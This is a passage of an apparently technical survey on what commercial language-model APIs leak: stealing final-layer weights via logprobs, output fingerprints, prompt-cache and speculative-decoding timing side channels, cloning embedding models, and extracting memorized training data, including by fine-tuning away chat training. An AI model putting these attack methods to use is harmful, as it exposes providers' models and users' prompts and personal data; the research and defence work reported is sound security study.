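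Both companies restricted the use of logit bias together with logprobs. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs the API returned. This meant users could no longer choose which tokens' logprobs they saw. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user pointed out that the API now returned the top 20 logprobs instead of the top five.

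This makes the attack take more queries but doesn't prevent it. A customer who sees only text can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs it. In the toy example, the fifth token overtakes the fourth when its bias passes 8, which again shows that its logit is 8 lower. Carlini and colleagues' best text-only method needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the original attack.

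They estimate that the fix raises the overall cost about tenfold. Recovering a matrix like ada's would still cost only $40, while recovering that of the gpt-3.5-turbo chat model would cost $80,000, so the fix protects large models much better than small ones. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker has to pay the full price only once. Once the attacker has mapped the space that a model's outputs occupy, anyone with the map can reconstruct a new list of logits from about $d$ of its values.

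Carlini and colleagues also tried disguising the model itself. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding fake columns to its final matrix and feeding them random noise. The columns were strong enough to look real but barely changed the model's predictions. Adding noise directly to the logits hides the width less effectively. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports tests on a toy model of width 64 that recovered the correct width at every noise level tried, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Storing weights at lower precision, as many providers do to save memory, didn't hide the width either. Carlini's team got the same width from LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

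### Which APIs still return logprobs

By late 2026, many of the newest commercial models returned no logprobs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still returns them, and GPT-5.1 does when the customer turns reasoning off, according to a developer's tests in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user wrote that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered them since o1-preview, the first such model. Customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, whose settings run from "low" to "max", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

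Google has also restricted access to logprobs. A developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The report about 2.5 Flash conflicts with an October 2025 claim by Finlayson's team that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs.

It is unclear how much of this retreat is due to the attack on the last layer, because logprobs reveal other things too. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as a provider's standing instructions. A full list of logprobs contains only about $d$ independent numbers, so the researchers can compress it to that length without losing information. This makes it practical to combine the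 lists from many steps of an answer.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers, trained to guess properties of a model's input from its logits, beat chance on many properties that the question to the model had not mentioned, even with only the top 20 logits. OpenAI has returned a top-20 list since its 2024 fix, so blocking the theft of the final matrix did not make logprobs harmless. Withholding logprobs altogether prevents these uses, but it also stops outsiders from using them to check which model is answering.

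### Identifying a model from its outputs

Such a check works because every model has its own set of possible outputs. In the toy model, the third logit always equals the first plus the second, the fourth equals twice the first plus the second, and the fifth equals the first minus the second. The list (2, 3, 5, 7, 0) breaks the last rule, so a different model must have produced it. The outputs of a model with 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,024 follow about 49,000 rules of this kind, and two models are very unlikely to share them.

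In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues used these rules as a signature. They took an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model saved at many points during training. The output fit the rules of that checkpoint but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

A customer could use this to detect what a provider has changed. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the rules stay the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the rules change too, the provider has altered the final matrix. The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model as its own, though slight retraining might evade it.

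Anyone who has collected enough outputs can forge this signature. For example, adding the toy model's logits for prompts A and B gives (1, 1, 2, 3, 0), which follows all three rules although the model never produced it.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) derives a stricter test from the normalization step. Suppose the toy model rescales every hidden vector to length 1. Then the squares of the first two logits must add up to 1. The logits for A and B pass this test, but in the forged list the squares add up to 2. In general, hidden vectors of a fixed length lie on a sphere, and the final matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the model is wide, so genuine outputs must lie on the ellipse.

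The team compared outputs from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

With any method now known, an attacker would have to work out the shape of the ellipse before forging an output that passes. This takes about $d^2/2$ outputs, compared with $d$ for the simpler signature. The team estimated that, at September 2025 prices, collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

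The attacker then has to fit the ellipse, and doubling the width multiplies the computing time by 64, so small models get the least protection, as with the 2024 fix. The team fitted the ellipse for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. Extrapolating from models of up to width 256, they estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn against taking that number too literally.

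The team proposes that providers give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the ellipse. But the user would need those logprobs, which most of the newest models no longer return. The test also covers only one token at a time, so someone could fake an answer by combining genuine logprobs saved from many different answers.

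### Attempts to go below the last layer

The attack on ada works because the model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication. Each layer below it includes a nonlinear step that bends flat sets of vectors into curved ones, so counting directions no longer works. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this in 2024. According to Khilar, nobody had extended the attack past one layer as of June 2026.

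Some researchers have tried to get around the obstacle. *Logit Leakage Model Clone*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's vulnerability database, describes an attack that recovers the final matrix with fewer than 10,000 queries and then builds a clone of the model. The clone imitates the model's behaviour, but the attack still recovers exact weights only for the last layer, and it needs an API that returns unrounded logits or logprobs. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) is a theoretical study of when an efficient algorithm could copy an entire model through queries. It covers a simpler class of models that includes hidden Markov models, which researchers used for language long before transformers.

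Khilar argues that even a better attack could not recover many of the deeper weights, because they don't affect the outputs. Khilar built a toy network of width 64 whose inputs varied in only eight directions, and examined the layer below the final matrix. That layer's first matrix has 2,048 weights, of which 1,792, or 87.5%, act only on the other 56 directions, which never occur in the inputs. Changing these weights didn't change the outputs beyond rounding error. Adding two units whose effects cancelled out also left the outputs unchanged, so even the layer's size could not be determined from them.

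An attacker who recovers the final matrix up to a rotation can also recover the hidden vectors up to the same rotation. In Khilar's network, these vectors spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only about eight, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that spans a two-dimensional plane. From this surface, an attacker could learn how much information passed through the deeper layer, but not the layer's weights.

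Khilar acknowledges that how far this applies to real language models is an open question. The 87.5% comes from restricting the inputs to eight directions, and a production model's inputs may use far more. A thief also may not care about weights that have no effect, since any set of weights that gives the same outputs would work just as well as the original, and Khilar's result doesn't rule out finding one.

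## Commercial embedding models: architecture from response times and copies from outputs

The attack on ada relied on logits, which an embedding model doesn't produce. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, called an embedding, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A company can embed all its help pages once, embed each customer's question as it arrives, and return the pages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In an example with only two coordinates, if a question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a page at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a page at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.

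Embedding models are typical of the small models that providers sell through an API. They can reveal more than their low price and lack of text output suggest, because customers routinely send them millions of documents and the API returns every coordinate of each embedding.

### How a cached prefix revealed an architecture

When a transformer reads a prompt, each layer computes intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, which other tokens draw on. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The keys and values for the first 1,000 tokens are therefore the same whatever comes next, so a server can store them and reuse them for any prompt that begins with those tokens. Providers sell this as prompt caching. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), OpenAI caches long prompts automatically, Anthropic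 lets developers mark which parts to cache, and Google offers both automatic and manual caching.

The answer starts sooner because the server skips some work. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this time difference to audit 17 API providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each a separate token. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers timed the response. For comparison, they timed responses to prompts made of fresh random letters, which no cache could contain. They collected 250 timings of each kind.

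Without caching, both sets of timings would come from the same distribution. The team checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the share of possible cache hits that have arrived gets ahead of the share of certain misses. If 25% of the possible hits but none of the misses arrive within 40 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 0.25. The team required the probability of seeing a largest gap at least that big without caching to be below $10^{-8}$. They divided that threshold by three because they tried 1, 5 and 25 victim requests, and by another two where they could use both their own clock and the server's reported time. A test with 25 victim requests used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

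They found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared Claude 3 Haiku's cache only within a customer's organization, as its documentation stated. OpenAI also limited GPT-4o mini's cache to a customer's organization, but shared the cache of its embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, between all customers.

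Five victim requests were too few to detect this on text-embedding-3-small, but 25 gave a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$. OpenAI may have spread requests over several servers with separate caches. In one series of 25 identical requests, the first fast response came on the tenth. Six responses took between 32 and 39 milliseconds, and the other 19 took at least 76.

The cache hits also revealed the model's architecture. Many embedding models are encoders, in which every token draws on all the others, including later ones. In an encoder, changing the last 250 letters would also change the deeper layers' results for the first 4,750, leaving the server almost nothing to reuse. Since text-embedding-3-small responded faster when a text shared its beginning with an earlier one, it had to be decoder-only, assuming it was a transformer. OpenAI had never published this. Gu and colleagues also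 checked that a new ending produced a new embedding, which ruled out a server that simply returned stored answers for similar texts. They did not test text-embedding-3-large, which may well share the design.

Small changes in the vectors were also a clue to caching. On a cache hit, each coordinate differed from its usual value by roughly 0.0001 or less, perhaps because OpenAI stored the cached results at lower precision.

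An attacker could check whether another customer had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. The team could not reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token and because each guess was also cached, which spoiled repeat measurements.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed text-embedding-3-small before the paper came out. Separate caches protect customers from each other but don't hide the architecture, because one customer can send both the original prompts and the later ones that test the cache. To hide it, OpenAI would have to turn caching off or delay cached responses.

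### Shared caches after the fixes

The fixes appear to have held for customers who deal with a provider directly. *CacheProbe* (2026) reports no sign of cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. But many developers use a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The same audit found sharing between accounts at all three providers when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter with its default credentials. If a gateway sends everyone's requests under its own credentials, they all appear to the provider to come from one customer.

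At Fireworks, response times alone gave strong evidence ($p = 4 \times 10^{-15}$). At Groq, the timing evidence was inconclusive, but the API's count of cached tokens showed a hit on every cross-account request. At OpenAI, the API reported a hit on 4.8% of cross-account requests. Providers report this count so that customers can check their discounts, but it also reveals cache hits without timing measurements. *KeyPooling* (2026) uses the same count to study services that pool provider credentials.

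Later laboratory attacks have also recovered unknown text more successfully than Gu and colleagues did. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reran a published attack that tries to identify the next token of another user's prompt from 467 candidates. It succeeded 92% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33% on an 8-billion one and 6% on a 1.8-billion one. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time and is easier to detect. These tests favoured the attacker because the server handled only one request at a time. Gu and colleagues found no clear effect of model size with long shared prefixes, which are much easier to detect.

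### Copying an embedding model for under $300

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) used embeddings to build working substitutes for two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. The OpenAI model returned 3,072 coordinates and cost $0.13 per million tokens, while the Cohere model returned 1,024 and cost $0.10. The student models were two sizes of BERT, an open-weight encoder, with 110 million and 340 million parameters.

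The team sent each API about 9.2 million search queries and web passages from MS MARCO, a public dataset. They trained on 8.7 million of the resulting pairs of text and embedding and used the rest to choose the best version of each student. The training loss was the negative of the average cosine similarity:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{t_i \cdot s_i}{\lVert t_i \rVert \, \lVert s_i \rVert}$$

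Here $t_i$ is the teacher's embedding of text $i$ and $s_i$ is the student's. If the teacher returns (0.6, 0.8) and the student returns (0.8, 0.6), the loss for that text is −0.96. A perfect match gives −1. Because BERT's vectors usually have fewer dimensions than the teacher's, the team added a final matrix that converts them to the same number of dimensions. They also tried a contrastive loss, which pushes the embeddings of different texts apart, but in a smaller experiment it scored at most 47.1, compared with 52.1 for the simpler loss.

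The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Renting a GPU cost $77 for the smaller student's 104 hours of training and $198 for the larger one's 268 hours. The most expensive copy therefore cost about $286.

The scores below are nDCG@10, which is higher when a search places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. If only one document is relevant, a search scores 100 for ranking it first and 63 for ranking it second.

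| Test | Original | Smaller copy | Larger copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, MS MARCO searches | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Cohere, 17 other search tasks | 52.8 | 45.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI, MS MARCO searches | 71.7 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI, 17 other search tasks | 52.5 | 43.5 | 46.7 |

On the kind of text used for training, the copies of Cohere's model slightly outscored the original. On other tasks, the larger copies kept about 89% of the originals' scores, but the share varied a lot. The larger copy of OpenAI's model scored 88.0 at finding duplicate questions, close to the original's 88.9, but 28.4 on biomedical searches, where the original scored 41.0.

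The copies are more useful for their compatibility with the originals than as search models. When Tamber and colleagues kept the document embeddings from Cohere's model and used the larger copy only for the queries, the score on the 17 other tasks was 51.9, less than a point below the original's. A customer could therefore keep an existing index of documents and stop paying for queries. A spammer could use a copy to work out which pages the original would rank highly. Someone who only wanted a good search model had little reason to make a copy. Tamber and colleagues mention a model built on the smaller BERT that scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, where OpenAI's scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0.

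Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. On MS MARCO searches, a student trained on 100,000 of Cohere's embeddings scored 67.5, while one trained on 400,000 of OpenAI's scored 64.9. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model also started out as BERT, because Cohere had published a BERT-type tokenizer and limited inputs to 512 tokens, as BERT does. They advise providers to build on models that are harder to guess and to reveal less about them.

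If they are right, a design fact like the one Gu and colleagues found could help a thief choose a better student. But the team didn't try a decoder-only student on OpenAI's model, so nobody knows how much it would have helped.

The two leaks need different defences. OpenAI could hide its model's architecture by delaying cached responses, without changing the embeddings customers get. It can't prevent copying by withholding the embeddings, because they are the product, and a thief collects them the same way an honest customer does.

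Embeddings can expose customers' data too. An attacker who obtains a database of embeddings can guess the text that produced one, embed the guess through the same API, compare the two vectors and correct the guess. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested this on text-embedding-3-small with texts of 60 to 80 characters. With up to five rounds of correction, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The texts were very short, but a database of embeddings needs the same protection as the documents it was made from.

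### What speculative decoding leaks

Some small models assist a larger one without the customer seeing them. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The server keeps the proposals up to the first rejection, takes the next token from the target model, and starts again.

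If the draft model gives a proposed token probability $q$ and the target model gives it $p$, the server accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the target model did, so that the final text follows the target model's probabilities exactly. The overall chance of acceptance is the overlap between the two distributions, $\sum \min(p, q)$ (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026, *Speedbumps*). In the earlier example, the target model gave "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the draft model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.09, so the server accepts 83% of proposals.

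Text that the draft model predicts well therefore comes out faster and in larger bursts. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider, can observe this pattern even though the text is encrypted.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested what an eavesdropper could learn from response times. They could tell with 94.7% accuracy which of two known requests a user had sent to GPT-3.5. On the ChatGPT website, they could distinguish medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, and identify which of ten languages a conversation was in about half the time. Within both the GPT and Claude families, larger models leaked more information than smaller ones.

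They also found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests equally fast, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy ones. OpenAI had evidently adopted speculative decoding or another method that spends less time on easy text, though the timings didn't show which.

Packet sizes can reveal more than timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded responses to 50 known medical questions and trained a classifier to recognize each question from the sizes of its encrypted packets. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter target, the classifier reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. On a remote server using another speculation method, accuracy was 77.6% from packet sizes and 14.4% from timing alone. When users rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to between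 19% and 40%, depending on the method.

Speculative decoding thus mainly exposes users' data, but it also exposes parts of the drafting system. Wei and colleagues worked out two settings of one method. They also extracted about 200,000 text sequences in three hours from another method, which drafts by looking up text in a database instead of running a small model. The pattern of acceptances must contain some information about a draft model's predictions, but neither team recovered a draft model's weights or copied one.

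### What the defences cost

The table lists measured results for the main defences. Without them, the cache attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time. In the setting used for the padding tests, also without defences, attackers could identify 49% to 100% of the medical questions from packet sizes.

| Defence | What the attacker still achieves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | At most 1% success | First token 44–46% later on a 14-billion-parameter model |
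| Delaying every sensitive request | About 0% | First token after 417 ms instead of 149 ms |
| Delaying only suspected probing | At most 0.4% | 150 ms normally, 418 ms under attack |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 2–3% of questions identified | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 4–27% | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text |
| Sending tokens from 20 steps together | 9–52% | Text appears in bursts |
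| Sending at a fixed pace, every 10 ms | No timing signal | 50–300% more bandwidth, almost no delay |
| Sending at a fixed pace, every 80 ms | No timing signal | Under 10% more bandwidth, 4–13 ms delay per token |

How much separate caches slow a service depends on how often different customers send the same text. Gu and colleagues expected the slowdown to be small, since strangers rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. Yan and Zhang measured the 44–46% slowdown with 500 simulated users sending prompts from one public dataset, a workload that suits shared caches. The slowdown should be much smaller for a service whose customers mostly send their own documents.

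Yan and Zhang's own system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and delays responses only when one user tries several different continuations of the same sensitive text. An attacker can hardly avoid this, because each response reveals at most one bit, whether the cache had a match, so a secret with 30 bits of uncertainty takes at least 30 guesses. Mirage answers the first guess at full speed, then delays hits so that they look like misses. In Yan and Zhang's tests, a delayed response still leaked about 0.06 bits, so the remaining 29 bits would take at least 480 more guesses. A better statistical attack would lower that number. Mirage also keeps a separate tally for each logged-in user, so someone with many accounts would presumably get one fast guess from each. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) is similar but stops sharing a suspicious prefix instead of delaying the response.

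Full padding adds little data in absolute terms, despite the 230-fold increase, because the text in each packet is only a few bytes long. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude's API wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting. Padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make such a packet about eight times larger, and a thousand padded packets would total just over a megabyte.

The slower fixed pace works poorly for fast models. At one message every 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would have to put eight in each message. Turning off speculative decoding would remove its leaks without padding, but Wei and colleagues say it is two to five times as fast as ordinary decoding. The total response time would still be exposed, and it grows with the number of tokens in the answer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an attack that uses this signal, which is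 harder to remove because all modern language models write one token after another.

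## Training data recovered from models and tokenizers

Besides what users are typing, an API can expose a model's training data, which may include copyrighted books, personal details and passwords.

### How researchers measure memorization

A language model has memorized a passage from its training data if it can reproduce the passage from its weights, word for word or nearly so. The usual test gives the model the beginning of the passage and checks whether the next 50 tokens it produces match the original exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

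The 50-token requirement, roughly 25 to 38 words, guards against chance matches. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared large training sets with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

The 2022 study tested GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the public dataset they were trained on. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data. But given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times. Longer prompts also increased the share of test passages that the largest model completed, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. These rates are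 far higher than for typical text because the researchers chose many repeated passages.

### Smaller models usually memorize less

On the same test set, each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced. On 1,000-token passages drawn at random from the Pile, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. A GPT-2 model that had not trained on the Pile did so 2% of the time, so some of these endings were easy to guess. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same trend in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

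This counts in favour of exposing small models. Nasr's team measured the difference by generating a billion tokens from each of many open-weight models. They then counted the distinct 50-token sequences that matched the model's training data or, if that was secret, a large collection of web text.

| Family | Smaller model | Sequences found | Larger model | Sequences found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
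| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 365,000 | 6 billion | 591,000 | 1.6 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 811,000 | 6.9 billion | 1,281,000 | 1.6 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 39,000 | 6.7 billion | 109,000 | 2.8 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 102,000 | 40 billion | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 628,000 | 65 billion | 2,935,000 | 4.7 |

Within a model family, smaller models leaked less training data, but not in proportion to their size. The smaller LLaMA model has about a ninth of the larger one's parameters but leaked more than a fifth as many sequences. This pattern did not hold across families. The smaller LLaMA leaked three times as many sequences as the much larger Falcon 40B, and in the 2022 study, even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data, and that data only partly overlapped with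 the Pile.

Commercial small models may memorize more than their size suggests. Developers often train them for an unusually long time, because this improves the model without making it more expensive to run. Memorization rises if the longer training repeats the same text, as Nasr and colleagues found in models trained on several passes over their data. More varied text has the opposite effect. In small experimental models, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found less memorization with larger training sets. Outsiders seldom know whether a provider repeated text or added more varied text.

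### Ten thousand passages from gpt-3.5-turbo

OpenAI's low-cost chat model in 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed to leak almost no training data when given ordinary prompts. Nasr's team generated 50 million tokens this way, and only 0.02% of them belonged to a copied 50-token sequence. The team then found an unusual kind of request that made the model switch from its chat style to raw, web-like text, some of it copied from training data.

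The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, code, research abstracts and people's contact details. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some the model had memorized.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers merged four public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with the model's outputs. The search missed some copied text. When they looked up 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 of these outputs had matches in the collection.

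The model emitted over 93% of the recovered passages only once, which suggests that many more remained. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million sequences. The team thought the true total was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this estimate assumes that gpt-3.5-turbo behaves like GPT-Neo.

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. In their paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw but don't describe what the company changed. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried.

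A related model had memorized much of the same text. The team took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had produced and gave the beginning of each to that model and to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had less chat training. With this ordinary prompting, gpt-3.5-turbo completed only 3.5% of the passages, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. Both had evidently learned the passages in the initial phase of training, and chat training had hidden them without removing them.

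The later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), adds a second method, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the chat training. Cooper, a co-author, notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the work recovered pieces of New York Times articles.

### How a tokenizer reveals a data mix

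Providers often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs. Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with text split into single bytes, which in English are letters, spaces and punctuation marks. It merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The list of merges therefore ranks what was common in the tokenizer's training data. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code and rare in prose.

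Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn such a ranking into percentages. Suppose a tokenizer's training data was a mixture of English and code, and that samples of each contain these pairs, per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 40 |
| t + h | 20 | 4 |
| r + e | 12 | 14 |

Let $a$ be the share of code. If the first merge was the semicolon pair, that pair must have been at least as common as "th", so $40a \ge 20(1-a) + 4a$, and $a$ is at least 36%. If the second merge was "th", it must have been at least as common as "re", so $20(1-a) + 4a \ge 12(1-a) + 14a$, and $a$ is at most 44%. Together, the two merges put the share of code between 36% and 44%.

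With many categories and merges, the general condition at step $t$ is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$, $m$ is the pair that the tokenizer merged, $p$ is any other pair, and $c$ counts how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. The samples never match the real training data exactly, so a few conditions will conflict. A linear program then finds the shares that violate them least. For commercial tokenizers, this can take up to a day of computing, but it requires no queries to the model.

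Hayase's team tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guesses. Five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, were harder to tell apart, with a typical error of about 1.3 points. Poorly matched samples also raised the error, to about 1.7 points when the team used Wikipedia samples for tokenizers trained on general web text in ten languages.

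| Tokenizer | Other models that use it | Inferred training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 63% code, 3% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | o1, o3, gpt-oss, GPT-5 | 39% non-English text |
| Claude 1 | Claude 2 | 58% code, 39% English |
| Gemma | Probably Gemini, in longer form | 46% English, 28% non-English text |

A tokenizer published with a small model can reveal something about a flagship model that shares it. Google's small open-weight Gemma models use a subset of the Gemini tokenizer. Hayase's team thinks Google probably made this subset by cutting Gemini's list of merges short, in which case the team's estimate of the training data for Gemma's tokenizer also holds for Gemini's.

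However, the method measures the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the data for its first LLaMA model, but the tokenizer's merges imply a share of 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate, book-heavy dataset. If a provider reuses an older tokenizer, the method also can't detect data the provider added after training it.

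This method needs the tokenizer's list of merges, so it has been blocked for Anthropic's models starting with Claude 3, when the company stopped publishing its tokenizer. Some official information is now available. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, covers types and quantities of training data and states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model.

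### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with the same tokenizer as GPT-5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the weights to find out more.

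The length of the vector that a model assigns to a token gives a clue to whether the token appeared in training, because training can gradually shrink the vectors of tokens that never appear. Finke found about 936 very short vectors, mostly belonging to reserved tokens and unused bytes, which probably never appeared in training. The vectors of Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites were among the longest.

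Finke then asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions and both gpt-oss models to translate 50 of these Chinese tokens, four times each. A model receives only the token's number, not its characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the phrase appeared in its training data. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time, GPT-5 nano got 8 and GPT-5 mini got 4. GPT-5 got seven of nano's eight right every time, and the eighth at least twice. In this small test, the tokens that nano, the cheapest model, translated consistently were a good guide to what the flagship could translate, but they included only seven of the 18 that the flagship got right every time.

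The open weights of gpt-oss made the search much shorter but weren't essential to it. Measuring the vectors required them, but the translation test needed only an API and the public token list. Without the weights, a researcher could have tested all 200,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, four short requests per token would cost about $24 in total, assuming 50 input and 50 output tokens per request and no hidden reasoning.

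The evidence about where the phrases came from is weaker. Phrases that the models recognized more often also tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.448). Finke calls this weak evidence that OpenAI used text from GitHub, since those phrases may be more common everywhere. One reader objected that many things affect a vector's length, and that the explanation for the short vectors assumes training details that OpenAI may not have published. That objection applies to the analysis of the weights and doesn't affect the translation results.

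### Books and credentials from newer models

An attempt to extract a passage may fail only because it didn't use enough queries. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes rating an API by the average number of queries an attacker would need, written as $2^b$. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance, the whole passage comes out about once in 194 tries, so $b$ is about 7.6. At 50% per token, it would take $2^{50}$ tries, or about a quadrillion.

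Sampling controls can lower this number sharply. If the customer can make the model always choose the most likely token, it will produce a passage whose tokens all rank first on the first try. The measure therefore uses the ranks of the correct tokens, which lets a provider estimate the risk without generating huge numbers of answers.

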